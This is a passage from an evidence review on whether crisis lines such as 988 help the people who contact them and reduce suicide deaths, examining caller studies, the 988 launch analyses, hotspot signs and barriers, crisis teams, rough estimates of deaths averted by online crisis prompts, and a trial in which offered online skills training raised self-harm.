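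## Whether crisis lines help the people who reach them

When a prompt refers people to a crisis line, the benefit of that referral is limited by how much the line helps them. Nearly all callers interviewed by researchers say the call helped. It is much less clear how they would have fared without it.

### What happens on a call or chat

A caller to 988 first hears a recorded menu with options for veterans and Spanish speakers. The call then goes to a local centre and, if nobody there answers within a set time, to a national backup, according to *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics* from SAMHSA, the federal agency that oversees 988. The average call lasted 14 minutes in 2024, Good Morning America reported.

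The counsellor tries to calm the caller, mainly by listening, and assesses the risk. The Lifeline's standards distinguish a desire to die, an intent to act on it, the capability to do so, and "buffers" such as close ties to other people. Desire is fairly common, and under the standards it is not a sign of imminent danger if either intent or capability is absent.

The counselor and caller then work out how the caller can stay safe. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 suicidal callers for *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*. About 73 percent remembered making a plan for the time after the call, 67 percent remembered making one for any future crisis, and 49 percent remembered a referral to mental health services.

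Chats follow a similar course. *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking* (Baldofski, Kohls and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical case from krisenchat, a German service for people under 25. A young woman first mentions an argument with her father, and reveals that she is suffering violence at home only after several supportive messages. The counsellor then looks for a local women's organisation that can help.

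In the most dangerous cases, the counsellor may send an ambulance or the police. In *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016), counsellors reported on 491 calls from people they judged to be at imminent risk. They sent emergency services with the caller's agreement on 19.1 percent of these calls and without it on 24.6 percent. On 39.1 percent, the danger fell enough that no rescue was needed.

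Emergency dispatches are rare among suicidal callers as a whole. The 132 counsellors who filed the reports said they each took about five suicide calls a week, or more than 20,000 in total over the study period. If they reported every imminent-risk call, emergency services were dispatched for about 1 percent of suicide calls.

### What monitors heard

Researchers can also assess calls by listening in, a method called silent monitoring. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* describes a study of 1,431 calls to an American network in 2003 and 2004. On half of the calls, counsellors did not ask about suicidal thoughts, and 15.6 percent of calls fell below minimum standards, for example because the counsellor showed no empathy. In four cases, the counsellor told the caller to go ahead with suicide. In two others, the researchers had to start an emergency rescue themselves.

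The Lifeline has since introduced standards for assessing risk and a policy on imminent danger. When researchers monitored ten Californian hotlines in 2014, counsellors at centres in the Lifeline network asked 77 percent of callers about current suicidal thoughts, compared with 52 percent at other centres. Practice seems to have improved, but people who follow a prompt to a hotline can still reach a counsellor who doesn't ask about suicidal thoughts.

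### How callers feel during and after the call

Gould, Kalafat and colleagues (2007), in *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2*, studied 1,085 suicidal callers to eight American centres. Counsellors asked them the same questions at the beginning and end of the call, and their intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain all fell. Among the 380 callers who were followed up, hopelessness and pain continued to fall over the next few weeks. Their intent to die did not fall further, and 43 percent had suicidal thoughts again.

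These callers were at high risk. More than half had attempted suicide before, and 8 percent had already taken some action to harm themselves when they called, according to a summary by Gould and Kalafat.

In the 2025 study, interviewers phoned callers an average of 13 days after their original call. Almost 98 percent said the original call had helped them, and 88.1 percent said it had stopped them from killing themselves, at least "a little". About 41 percent had had suicidal thoughts since that call.

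The 88.1 percent figure probably depends heavily on the wording of the question, which asked to what extent the call had stopped the person from killing themselves. When interviewers in the 2007 study simply asked what had been helpful, only 11.6 percent of suicidal callers said that the call had kept them from killing or harming themselves (Joiner et al., 2007).

The 2025 answers are also somewhat inconsistent. Of the callers interviewed, 111 said they had been "not at all likely" to act on their suicidal thoughts, but when asked whether the call had stopped them, only 44 answered that the question did not apply. So more than 50 people credited the call with preventing an act they had said was not at all likely. They may have been expressing gratitude more than estimating the call's effect.

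Outside observers have reported much smaller changes. In 1,206 monitored calls to centres in Quebec, suicidal urgency fell in 16 percent, stayed the same in 76 percent and rose in 8 percent. The scale ran from thoughts without a plan to a decision to act within 24 hours, so it could not show relief in callers who started at its lowest level. Even so, these ratings differ widely from what callers say in interviews.

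### A randomised trial of counsellor training

The strongest evidence that the conversation itself matters comes from a trial of ASIST, a training course for counsellors. Researchers randomly assigned 17 Lifeline centres to introduce the course on one of three dates, then monitored 1,507 calls in 2008 and 2009. Callers who spoke to an ASIST-trained counsellor were more likely to seem less suicidal by the end of the call (odds ratio 1.74, 95 percent confidence interval 1.39 to 2.18). They were also more likely to seem hopeful, and less likely to seem overwhelmed or depressed.

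If a counsellor's training changes how callers feel at the end of a call, time alone cannot explain all of the improvement. But the trial compared better calls with ordinary ones, so it does not show how callers would have felt without a call. It also measured nothing after the caller hung up.

Training doesn't always have such an effect. The Dutch helpline 113 trained some of its chat counsellors in motivational interviewing, a way of helping people find their own reasons to change. In *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, Janssen and colleagues compared the trained counsellors' chats with ordinary ones in a nonrandomised trial of 756 visitors. Visitors in both groups improved about equally.

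### Follow-up calls

Some centres phone suicidal callers again in the following days or weeks. In *Follow-up with callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline*, Gould, Lake and colleagues studied 550 people who had received these follow-up calls from 41 counsellors. Of those interviewed, about 80 percent said the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves, and 91 percent said it had kept them safe.

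That study had no comparison group either, but follow-up calls meet a need, because about two in five suicidal callers have suicidal thoughts again within weeks. A service can only call back people who consent and give a phone number. Many people choose a crisis line because it is anonymous, so a service cannot offer all of them a follow-up call.

### What happened to the referrals

*National Suicide Prevention Lifeline: Enhancing Mental Health Care* by Gould, Munfakh and colleagues (2012) reports interviews with 376 suicidal callers about two weeks after their calls. It found that 43.9 percent had followed through with a referral of any kind, which could include social services or another phone line. Among those with a mental health referral, 51.9 percent had used mental health care, though not always from the provider the counsellor suggested. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide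 prevention measures* cites the study for a simpler result, that 44 percent of callers with a referral later used mental health care.

Suicidal callers would probably have received much of that care anyway, because nearly half were already in treatment. The table shows how much the result depends on prior treatment.

| Suicidal callers with a mental health referral | Share |
|---|---|
| Already in treatment, used care after the call | 77.9% |
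| Not in treatment, used care after the call | 24.1% |
| Sent to a current or previous provider, followed through | 68.1% |
| Sent to a new provider, followed through | 14.3% |

Crisis lines therefore seem much better at sending people back to care than at getting them into it for the first time. Counsellors are only partly responsible for this difference. Among suicidal callers who used no care, 41 percent mentioned money or insurance, and two weeks is often too short to get a first appointment.

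The rate was similar among young people who used krisenchat. Four weeks after a chat, 48.6 percent reported that they had contacted the person or service their counsellor recommended, which was sometimes a parent or a school psychologist. But this figure is based on only 247 people, from a period in which the service received 10,614 requests. The follow-up covered only users who had received a recommendation and answered an earlier survey.

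### Text and chat services

Many people who see a prompt are already typing, so a text or chat service may suit them better than a call. In a survey of 13,130 users of the Lifeline's chat service, two thirds of those who were suicidal found the chat helpful, and 45 percent said they were less suicidal by the end. At Crisis Text Line, a separate American service, nearly 90 percent of the texters who answered a survey found the conversation helpful.

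These helpfulness rates are lower than the 98 percent for Lifeline calls, but that doesn't show that calls work better. People find it easier to be critical in an automated survey than in an interview with a person, and the users differ too.

Results were more mixed in a Dutch study of 526 chat logs. Raters judged that 20 percent of users seemed to feel better by the end and that 33 percent did not. For the rest, the logs presumably gave too little indication either way. Neither counsellors nor researchers can hear whether a user's voice becomes calmer in a text chat.

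Replacing counsellors with other users may be riskier. In a survey of 106 users of a moderated forum run by the same Dutch organisation, 35 percent felt better after using it, 53 percent felt no different and 12 percent felt worse.

### The missing comparison group

Most of these studies only measure callers before and after the call, so they cannot separate the effect of the service from recovery that would have happened anyway. The study of the Tumblr courses has the same limitation.

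A trial in the 2026 review illustrates the problem. Researchers screened 421 men for depression and suicide risk, gave them all information about services, and directed half of them to a website designed to reduce suicidal thoughts. Suicidal thoughts declined in that half, but they declined about as much in the other half, so without a comparison group the website would have appeared to work.

Researchers have avoided untreated comparison groups mainly because they consider it unethical to deny help to suicidal callers at random. As a result, *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* found only two randomised trials among 33 studies, and neither had an untreated group. The reviewers rated 80 percent of the studies at high risk of bias and only one at low risk.

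The 2026 review is more positive about crisis lines and describes the evidence as robust, but it did not formally assess the quality of the studies. It also overstates the telephone results by saying that all nine studies found less suicidal distress. One measured only the use of services, and another asked callers what they thought of follow-up calls.

Follow-up studies have a second weakness, which is that they include only people who agree to take part and whom researchers can reach.

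| Callers | At the start | Followed up | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal callers, eight US centres | 1,085 | 380 | 35% |
| Other callers in crisis, same centres | 1,617 | 801 | 50% |
| US callers with a referral | 1,245 | 654 | 53% |
| Callers to Quebec centres | 1,206 | about 105 | 9% |

The callers missing from these studies may well be worse off than those who took part. In the Chinese study of young high-risk callers, those researchers could not reach again were more likely to have reported high suicidal intent at the start of the call. In the 2025 American study, counsellors did not invite anyone who needed emergency services to take part, so the 98 percent who felt helped do not include the people in the greatest danger.

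### How many people use 988

People contacted 988 about 16.3 million times between July 2022 and December 2024 (Purtle, Mauri and colleagues, *Use of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline*, 2025). Calls made up 70 percent of these contacts, texts 18 percent and chats 12 percent. By May 2026 the total had passed 25 million (Open Minds, *SAMHSA Awards $255 Million To Vibrant Emotional Health*, 2026).

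Purtle and colleagues estimate that 1.6 percent of the population used the 988 Lifeline in 2024. The Lifeline does not publish data on repeat contacts, so they assumed an average of 1.5 contacts per person, based on data from Crisis Text Line. If the average were three, the share would be 0.8 percent.

In a 2025 survey, 8.9 percent of American adults reported a mental health crisis in the past year, according to MindSite News' *Are We Reaching People in Crisis*. Most people who seek help in a crisis do not call 988, and some seek no help at all, so a prompt could still bring many people to 988 if they want what it offers.

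### Whether anyone answers

In May 2024, 988 answered 88 percent of calls, 83 percent of chats and 97 percent of texts. In Alabama, centres within the state answered 68 percent of calls in July 2022 and 93 percent in June 2026, and the average wait fell from 46 to 17 seconds, according to the Alabama Department of Mental Health's *988* (2026).

Text and chat are less dependable than calls. GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, found that answer rates and waiting times for texts and chats had fluctuated. Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026) reports that response times in fiscal 2025 held steady for calls but varied widely for texts and chats.

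Answer rates leave out people who hang up during the recorded menu. Of about 1.8 million calls to 988 over four months in 2023, 44 percent ended before the system routed them to a centre, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Decreasing abandonment of calls to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*. Callers abandoned 11 percent of the remaining calls while waiting for a counsellor, so about half of all calls reached one (0.56 × 0.89 = 0.50). Some callers had presumably misdialled, and others may have called back later, but some probably became too nervous to continue.

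### The trial of a new phone menu

The US government tried to reduce these losses with a new recording. It was about ten seconds shorter than the old one and had a more conversational voice, a clearer explanation of what would happen next, and calmer hold music. In August 2023, callers were randomly assigned to hear the old or the new recording based on the last four digits of their phone numbers.

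Among 393,789 calls, the new, shorter recording raised the share that reached a counsellor by 0.7 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 1.3). Callers who got through did so nine seconds sooner, which is about the time cut from the recording. The Office of Evaluation Sciences estimates that the change would connect 36,000 more calls a year, and SAMHSA adopted it for all callers.

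A new recording that connects 36,000 more calls could be worthwhile, but it may help fewer than 36,000 more people, because some of those callers might otherwise have got through on a second try. The share of callers who got through within 24 hours of their first call rose by 0.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

The new menu also led more callers to press "1" for the Veterans Crisis Line, some probably by mistake. The researchers could not see what happened to those calls and excluded them. The menu thus removed about 8,700 calls from the analysis, six times the 1,400 additional connections the researchers attributed to it. The true gain could therefore be larger or smaller than 0.7 points.

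### What one additional contact is worth

The worked example at the start assumed that 90 percent of the additional calls a prompt produces reach a counsellor. If only half do, as in 2023, the estimate falls from 0.135 to 0.075 deaths averted per 100,000 displays. The drop is smaller if people who hang up try again.

When every counsellor at a chat service is busy, a prompt that sends more people there also lengthens the queue, and others may give up waiting. Krisenchat, for example, could not give some users a full session because demand was too high. Unless the service can add staff, a prompt at such times mostly changes who gets help rather than how many people do.

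The value of the conversation itself is even less certain. Suppose a prompt leads 100 suicidal people to dial 988 and 50 of them reach a counsellor. If those 50 answered like the callers in the 2025 interviews, about 49 would say the call had helped. If they resembled the callers in Quebec, observers would see suicidal urgency fall in 8, stay the same in 38 and rise in 4. Neither result shows how they would have felt without the call. People who needed a prompt to call may also respond differently from those who called on their own.

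## Effects on suicide deaths

No study appears to have measured whether online crisis prompts change the number of suicide deaths. The closest research is on larger interventions: the launch of the 988 hotline, a hit song about its predecessor, signs and barriers at places where suicides recur, and local crisis teams. The two main studies of 988 have conflicting results.

### Young people's suicides after the launch of 988

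Between July 2022, when 988 opened, and December 2024, 35,529 Americans aged 15 to 34 died by suicide. In an April 2026 research letter in JAMA, Patel, Liu and Jena compared that number with a forecast of 39,901. Deaths were 4,372, or 11.0 percent, below the forecast, according to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026).

To make the forecast, the researchers fitted a seasonal autoregressive integrated moving average model to death records from January 1999 until just before the 988 hotline launched, then ran it forward for two and a half years. The model predicts each quarter's deaths from earlier quarters, the direction of the trend, its recent errors and a pattern that repeats every year.

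The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3,395 to 5,349 fewer deaths than forecast. It accounts for uncertainty in the forecast if the old pattern had continued, but not for the possibility that something other than 988 changed the pattern. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* (Purtle, Mauri and colleagues, 2025) reports that the suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 24 rose by 62 percent between 2010 and 2020. A model fitted to a rising trend tends to predict a further rise, so some of the 4,372 fewer deaths may reflect a predicted increase that would not have happened even without 988.

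Some news reports describe the result wrongly. An Associated Press story by Shastri (2026), *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*, incorrectly gives the age range as 15 to 23 and says that England, one of the study's comparisons, had no comparable lifeline. England has the Samaritans, but it had no change like the switch to 988.

The launch combined a shorter number, which Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026) emphasises in its headline, with about $1.5 billion in government spending to expand the crisis centres and their staff. The forecast cannot separate the effects of these changes from each other, or from the effects of the publicity around them.

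### What the comparisons rule out

Patel and his co-authors made several comparisons to test whether 988 was responsible.

| Group | Suicide deaths compared with forecast | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 15 to 34, whole country | −11.0% | −13.1% to −8.7% |
| Ages 15 to 34, ten states where answered calls rose most | −18.2% | −21.1% to −15.2% |
| Ages 15 to 34, ten states where answered calls rose least | −10.6% | −13.2% to −7.9% |
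| Ages 65 and over, whole country | −4.5% | −7.1% to −1.8% |

Suicides among people over 65, who are less likely to use 988, also fell below the forecast, but by less. This suggests that something besides 988 was also reducing suicides. If the same influence lowered young people's suicides by 4.5 percent, 988 could account for the remaining drop of about 6.5 percentage points, or roughly 2,600 deaths. That number would be smaller if the other influences affected the young more than the old.

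The end of the pandemic is one such influence. *Youth Suicides Declined After Creation of National Hotline*, a New York Times report republished by the Miami Herald, quotes Jonathan Singer, a professor of social work, who recalled "a sense of optimism and hope" at that time. Schools, faith communities and social media were also introducing suicide prevention programmes around then, according to the report.

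Patel's team repeated the forecast without the pandemic years and again found fewer deaths than expected. Unusual numbers in 2020 and 2021 are therefore unlikely to have distorted the forecast, but leaving out those years cannot show whether the recovery afterwards lowered suicides. The comparison with England is more useful for that question, because England also went through the pandemic but had no similar fall in suicides among young people. This makes a general post-pandemic recovery a less likely explanation, but a recovery specific to the United States could still explain the fall, since the two countries' economies and health services differ.

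The researchers also checked deaths from cancer and found no significant change. This makes it less likely that a general improvement in young adults' health or an error in the death records explains the change in suicide deaths. The check does little to rule out more plausible alternative explanations, such as a school prevention programme or a more hopeful mood, because neither would be expected to reduce cancer deaths.

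### The difference between states

The comparison between states provides the most direct link between calls and deaths. Answered calls rose 146 percent, from 32,635 to 80,338 a month, in the ten states where use of the hotline grew most, and 24 percent, from 39,835 to 49,226 a month, in the ten where it grew least. Suicides fell further below the forecast in the states with more growth, and HealthDay (2026) reports that the difference was statistically significant.

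AJMC describes this as a potential dose-response relationship, in which more treatment goes with a larger effect. The national figure makes that doubtful. The ten high-growth states have about a sixth of the US population and the ten low-growth states somewhat more than a fifth. If their shares of expected deaths are similar, and the whole country was 11 percent below the forecast, the other 30 states must have been only about 9 percent below. Calls grew more in those 30 states than in the low-growth states, yet suicides apparently fell no further below the forecast. The researchers forecast the groups separately, so the numbers may not add up exactly, but the extra decline seems to be confined to the ten high-growth states.

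Those ten states may have had something else in common. *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, in Scientific American, quotes mental health policy researcher Michiko Ueda-Ballmer as saying that states with higher uptake may also be investing more in suicide prevention generally. Another possible factor is Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. All ten high-growth states listed in the article, including New York, Virginia and Missouri, had expanded Medicaid before 988 opened, while six of the ten low-growth states, including Texas and Tennessee, had not. Most of the studies of Medicaid expansion that Purtle and colleagues reviewed linked it to fewer suicides.

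Patel and his co-authors acknowledge that their study cannot establish cause and that suicide trends already differed between states. Patel was less cautious in interviews, telling the New York Times that suicide among young people was lower than it would have been without the programme. PolicyLab goes further in its post *Meeting Adolescents’ Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026), writing that "The question now is not whether 988 works" after acknowledging that the data do not show causality.

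An 11 percent effect would be large for a public policy. Purtle and colleagues cite a study in which laws requiring insurers to cover mental and physical illness equally reduced state suicide rates by about 4 percent, and another in which each additional dollar on the minimum wage was associated with a 1.9 percent reduction. An effect as large as 11 percent needs confirmation, but its size is not a reason to dismiss it, because some policies aimed at young people seem to have had effects as large as the one 988 is credited with.

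National figures since 2024 do not provide evidence that 988 reduces suicides. KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) reports that suicides at all ages peaked in 2022, declined through 2024 and then rose by nearly 250 in 2025. Use of 988 kept growing throughout this period. Deaths by the most common method reached their highest level in 2025, while deaths by other methods continued to fall. If 988 reduces suicides, its effect either depends heavily on the method or is small enough for other influences to outweigh it.

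Measures of suicidal behaviour also conflict. The number of Americans reporting a past-year suicide attempt in a national survey rose by 454,000 between 2021 and 2024, to 2.2 million, according to the Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Suicidal Thoughts and Suicide Attempts*. But KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that the share of emergency department visits involving a suspected suicide attempt was about 7 percent lower in 2025 than in 2021.

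### A study that found no reduction

The JAMA study seems to have drawn no published letters in reply. The main evidence against it is an August 2026 working paper, *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health*, in which Hansen, Kannan and Zhang found no detectable reduction in suicide deaths from the expansion of crisis centres that came with 988.

Before the launch, some states had many more unanswered calls than others, counting calls routed to a state that its own centres did not answer. Hansen and colleagues used this variation in a difference-in-differences analysis. After the launch, the number and share of calls answered rose more in states that had left more calls unanswered. If those increases saved lives, suicides should have fallen more in those states than elsewhere.

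In their working paper, Hansen and colleagues found no short-run reduction in suicide deaths, and they describe their estimates as precise enough to rule out even modest ones. Such precision is unusual in this field because suicide is rare and, as Purtle and colleagues note, studies of policies often lack the statistical power to detect a real effect. Hansen and colleagues also found no significant improvement in the population's mental health more broadly.

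The two results can both be right, because the studies measure different things. Patel's comparison with a forecast includes everything that changed after mid-2022, whether or not 988 caused it. Hansen and colleagues' method removes any change that all states shared. Because 988 launched in every state on the same day, their analysis would show no effect if it saved the same number of lives in each state.

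The extra capacity may also have made less difference to callers than it appears, because the national backup had already been connecting many of them to a counsellor, though one less familiar with local services.

Crisis prompts are more like the new number than the new staff, because they make the service easier to find without improving it. The working paper therefore doesn't show that additional contacts are useless. But it weakens the claim that the investment in crisis centres caused the decline in young people's suicides, so the main evidence for any effect of 988 on deaths now comes from the less reliable of the two methods.

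In *Lives on the Line*, an undergraduate thesis at Emory University, Zhu (2025) studied state funding for 988 centres. By the end of 2023, 28 states had passed laws to provide it. Passing such a law raised call volume by 4.3 percent but did not significantly reduce suicides. In a second analysis, each additional dollar of funding per resident was associated with 6.4 percent more calls and 0.5 percent fewer suicides. Moving from a poorly funded state (25th percentile) to a well-funded one (75th) would mean 18.3 percent more calls and 1.5 percent fewer suicides.

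An effect of that size is more plausible than 11 percent, but the evidence for it is weak. States that spend more on 988 may also spend more on other mental health services, which could also reduce suicides. Zhu also had to replace some withheld death counts with zeros, because the federal government does not publish counts below ten. A larger study of the phone fees that some states charge to fund 988 will include suicide deaths among its outcomes, according to *Design considerations for developing measures of policy implementation*.

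### A hit song about the hotline

In 2017, the American rapper Logic performed a hit song named after the Lifeline's old number. *Association of Logic’s hip hop song “1-800-273-8255” with Lifeline calls and suicides* (Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues, 2021) used daily US data from 2010 to 2018 to test whether Lifeline calls or suicides changed during periods when the song had wide public attention.

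The Swaddle's *Song ‘1‑800‑273‑8255’ May Have Helped Save Lives From Suicide* reports that the song brought nearly 10,000 additional calls and that suicides fell by 5.5 percent over three intervals. The article says the fall was among people aged 10 to 19, but the study covered the total US population.

The calls alone probably cannot account for a fall of that size in suicides across the whole population. About 45,500 Americans a year died by suicide between 2014 and 2019. If the three intervals lasted a month in total, a 5.5 percent reduction would be about 210 deaths, or one for every 48 additional calls. By comparison, if 988 averted all 4,372 of the deaths in Patel's study, it averted roughly one for every 1,800 additional contacts. That estimate compares the 16.3 million contacts that Purtle and colleagues counted up to December 2024 with KFF's June 2022 figure of 277,407 a month. The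 two counts may treat calls to the Veterans Crisis Line differently, so the result is approximate.

The song itself may have helped people who never called, because its story of seeking help and recovering from a crisis could have given some listeners hope. Chance or another event in those weeks may have lowered the number of suicides. If the reduction was limited to teenagers, it would involve far fewer deaths, and the calls could explain more of it.

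A summary from the Suicide Prevention Resource Center, *Association of the Song “1-800-273-8255” with Lifeline Calls and Suicides*, stresses that the study is observational but considers it well designed because it compares changes close in time to the event with a long baseline. A sudden event is easier to study this way than a gradual one. John Draper, who directed the Lifeline when Google launched its prompt, co-wrote the study.

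Results from a short period can't show whether the people who survived it were still alive a year later. The song also differs from a banner in almost every way, although both give a hotline number. The song reached millions of people who were not searching for anything, and they heard it repeatedly, often with friends. A banner shows a few words that people see for a few seconds. The result suggests that publicising a hotline number widely need not increase suicides, at least when a hopeful story comes with it.

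### Signs, telephones and barriers

Signs with a crisis number are the closest physical equivalent of an online crisis-hotline prompt. Authorities put them up at places where suicides have happened repeatedly, sometimes with a telephone connected to a crisis line. In both cases, a person sees the message when they may be in danger and has to decide whether to act on it.

*Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* (Cox, Owens and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes four approaches: physical barriers, signs and telephones that encourage people to seek help, surveillance or trained staff that make someone more likely to step in, and guidelines for the media. Authorities often use several together. If a site gets a barrier, cameras and a sign in the same year and suicides then fall, nobody can tell how much the sign contributed.

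Reviewers can separate the effects of different measures by looking at places that introduced only one. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* (2015), a meta-analysis, covered 18 studies of measures used alone or in combination. Few places try a sign by itself, so an estimate for signs will always rest on fewer studies than the total.

The best recent figures are for barriers. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides*, a meta-analysis of 17 studies found up to February 2025, estimates that barriers alone reduce suicides at a site by 91 percent (rate ratio 0.09, 95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). The reviewers also describe measures that encourage help-seeking as effective, but the 91 percent does not apply to them. Unlike a barrier, a sign works only if a person reads it and changes their mind.

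The meta-analysis found no evidence that suicides shifted to nearby sites of the same type after barriers went up. The rate ratio for those sites was 0.99, but the interval (0.72 to 1.38) includes a substantial increase. More reassuringly, suicides by the same method fell by 23 percent overall, which suggests that making one place safer can prevent deaths rather than move them elsewhere.

Even a good result for signs might overstate their effect, because authorities usually act after an unusually bad period, and suicides at the site would probably have fallen somewhat afterwards anyway. This return to normal could account for much of a moderate decline after a sign goes up, but it is unlikely to explain the 91 percent fall with barriers.

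People at such a site are also much more likely to be in immediate danger than most people who see a banner, and a telephone there may connect them to a counsellor in one step. Removing or demoting harmful search results would be the online equivalent of a barrier, so the evidence from these sites supports Borge and colleagues' preference for that approach.

### Crisis teams

A crisis team offers much more than a phone call, because its staff typically include a licensed clinician who assesses the person and can arrange a hospital bed or other treatment. Teams often work with crisis lines, so some callers eventually meet with a team.

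*Is access to crisis teams associated with changes in behavioral health mortality?* (Newton, Beetham and Busch, 2025) compared US counties that gained or lost a crisis team between 2014 and 2019 with counties where access did not change. In the 250 counties that gained a team, suicides rose by 3 percent relative to the comparison counties, but the change was not statistically significant (95% CI −1% to 8%). Counties that lost a team had no significant change either.

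Drug overdose deaths fell by 7 percent where a team arrived and rose by 13 percent where one closed. But the confidence interval for the fall reaches zero, and the rise was not statistically significant in a different model. The rise was also smaller and not significant in counties where the team closed but the mental health facility stayed open, so losing the facility may have mattered more than losing the team.

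The suicide estimate is quite precise. The counties that gained a team had about 11.8 million residents and, at the study's reported rate, roughly 2,200 suicides a year. The lower end of the interval corresponds to about 20 fewer deaths a year across all 250 counties. The true benefit could be larger only if something biased the comparison.

Counties might set up a team because suicides are rising, which would hide a benefit. The researchers also knew only whether a facility in the county reported having a team, not how many people the team saw. About a quarter of facilities chose not to appear in the directory they used, so some counties counted as having no team probably had one.

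A team that saw a few hundred people a year could help many of them without visibly changing the county's suicide rate. A study of prompts would have the same problem, made worse because a prompt offers each person less. The crisis-team result therefore doesn't prove that prompts fail, but it is a reason not to assume that better access to crisis services means fewer deaths.

### How many deaths prompts could avert

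The range of plausible effects can still be estimated for the United States. According to KFF, 988 has received close to 700,000 contacts a month since late 2025, or about 8 million a year. The other inputs in the table are assumptions.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| 988 contacts a year | 8 million | 8 million |
| Share of contacts that would not have happened without a prompt | 1% | 10% |
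| Additional contacts | 80,000 | 800,000 |
| Risk of suicide within a year, without the contact | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Reduction in that risk | 2% | 20% |
| Deaths averted a year | 1.6 | 800 |

The calculation for the high case is:

8,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.005 × 0.20 = 800 deaths averted

The assumed risks have some basis in national figures. In 2024, 14.3 million Americans reported serious thoughts of suicide, and about 49,000 die by suicide each year. If everyone who died had had such thoughts, the annual risk among people with them would be about 0.34 percent. Some callers are at higher risk, while others call about a different problem or on someone else's behalf. The low case assumes that most callers are in the second group.

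Any estimate of the share of contacts that prompts add is much harder to justify, because neither the platforms nor 988 seem to have published a figure. Ten percent would mean that 800,000 people a year contacted 988 only because a search engine, social network or AI assistant showed them the number. That is possible, since many people do not think of 988 unprompted. In the Ueda-Ballmer survey of adults under 50, far more people named generative AI than the hotline as a possible source of support. But one percent may be closer, because people seldom click on prompts and many callers would have found the number anyway.

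The high case assumes a generous benefit of one death averted for every 1,000 additional contacts. The rate would be one for every 1,800 if 988 accounts for all of Patel's result. At that lower rate, prompts would avert about 44 deaths a year if they added 1 percent of contacts and about 440 if they added 10 percent. If the working paper's null result also holds for additional contacts, prompts would avert close to zero deaths with either increase.

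The table also counts every contact as a different person who reaches a counsellor. If people contact 988 an average of 1.5 times, as Purtle and colleagues assumed, and only the first contact lowers their risk, the high case falls to about 530 deaths. Abandoned calls would lower it further. As in the first worked example, the table leaves out harm and help from elsewhere, such as hotlines outside the 988 network. In 2024, the network included only about 200 of the country's 573 hotline centres.

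Even 800 deaths would be only about 1.6 percent of US suicides in a year. Patel's forecast for young people alone had a margin of error of nearly 1,000 deaths over two and a half years. Prompts have also spread gradually since 2010, so there is no single launch date from which to measure a change. National death statistics could therefore easily look the same whether prompts avert hundreds of deaths a year or none.

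## Whether prompts can do harm

A crisis prompt may make a person who wanted to talk feel dismissed. Someone who fears the police or a forced hospital stay may learn to hide suicidal thoughts from the search engine or chatbot. Frequent false alarms may teach people to ignore the message, and a company may decide that showing it is all it has to do. These possible harms weaken supporters' common argument that even a tiny benefit would justify a prompt because showing a phone number costs almost nothing and cannot hurt anyone.

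No study seems to have measured whether hotline banners increase self-harm. The closest evidence is a large trial in which self-harm increased after a different low-cost offer.

### A trial in which self-harm rose

Dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT) combines individual and group sessions over a long period. In earlier trials it reduced repeated self-harm among people who had volunteered for treatment. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a much cheaper version would help if health systems offered it to everyone at risk.

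The trial involved 18,882 adult outpatients at four American health systems. All had reported on a routine depression questionnaire that they had thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half of the previous 14 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to usual care, an offer of online skills training or an offer of care management.

The researchers never contacted patients in the usual-care group, who did not know about the study. The trial's protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, calls this a modified Zelen design, in which researchers randomly assign people before seeking their consent. The results therefore include people who would never have volunteered, and a fair test of a banner would include them too.

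Both offers began with an online message that expressed concern and described the service. People who did not reply got a reminder after three days, and the researchers repeated the invitation four and eight weeks later. The skills training used short videos to teach mindfulness, mindfulness of current emotion, paced breathing and "opposite action" (acting against the urge an emotion brings), and a coach sent messages encouraging practice. In care management, staff regularly asked patients about suicidal thoughts, recommended follow-up care and informed their clinicians.

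| | Usual care | Care management | Skills training |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 6,187 | 6,230 | 6,227 |
| Ever took part | | 31% | 39% |
| Took part beyond nine months | | 17% | 2% |
| People who harmed themselves within 18 months | 162 (3.1%) | 172 (3.3%) | 206 (3.9%) |
| Hazard ratio compared with usual care (97.5% CI) | | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |

The hazard ratio of 1.29 means that people offered skills training harmed themselves at a rate 29 percent higher than people in usual care. That is about one more person for every 120 offered the training, including those who ignored the offer. The paper's abstract gives the share who harmed themselves in usual care as 3.27 percent, the same as for care management. This is probably a misprint, since the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022) gives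 3.1 percent. Only 45 of the 540 events were deaths, too few to show whether the training affected suicides.

### How firm the result is

The confidence interval only just excludes no effect, and recorded self-harm could have risen without any rise in self-harm itself. Patients in regular contact with a coach may have been more willing to go to hospital after harming themselves, or to tell a doctor that an injury was deliberate.

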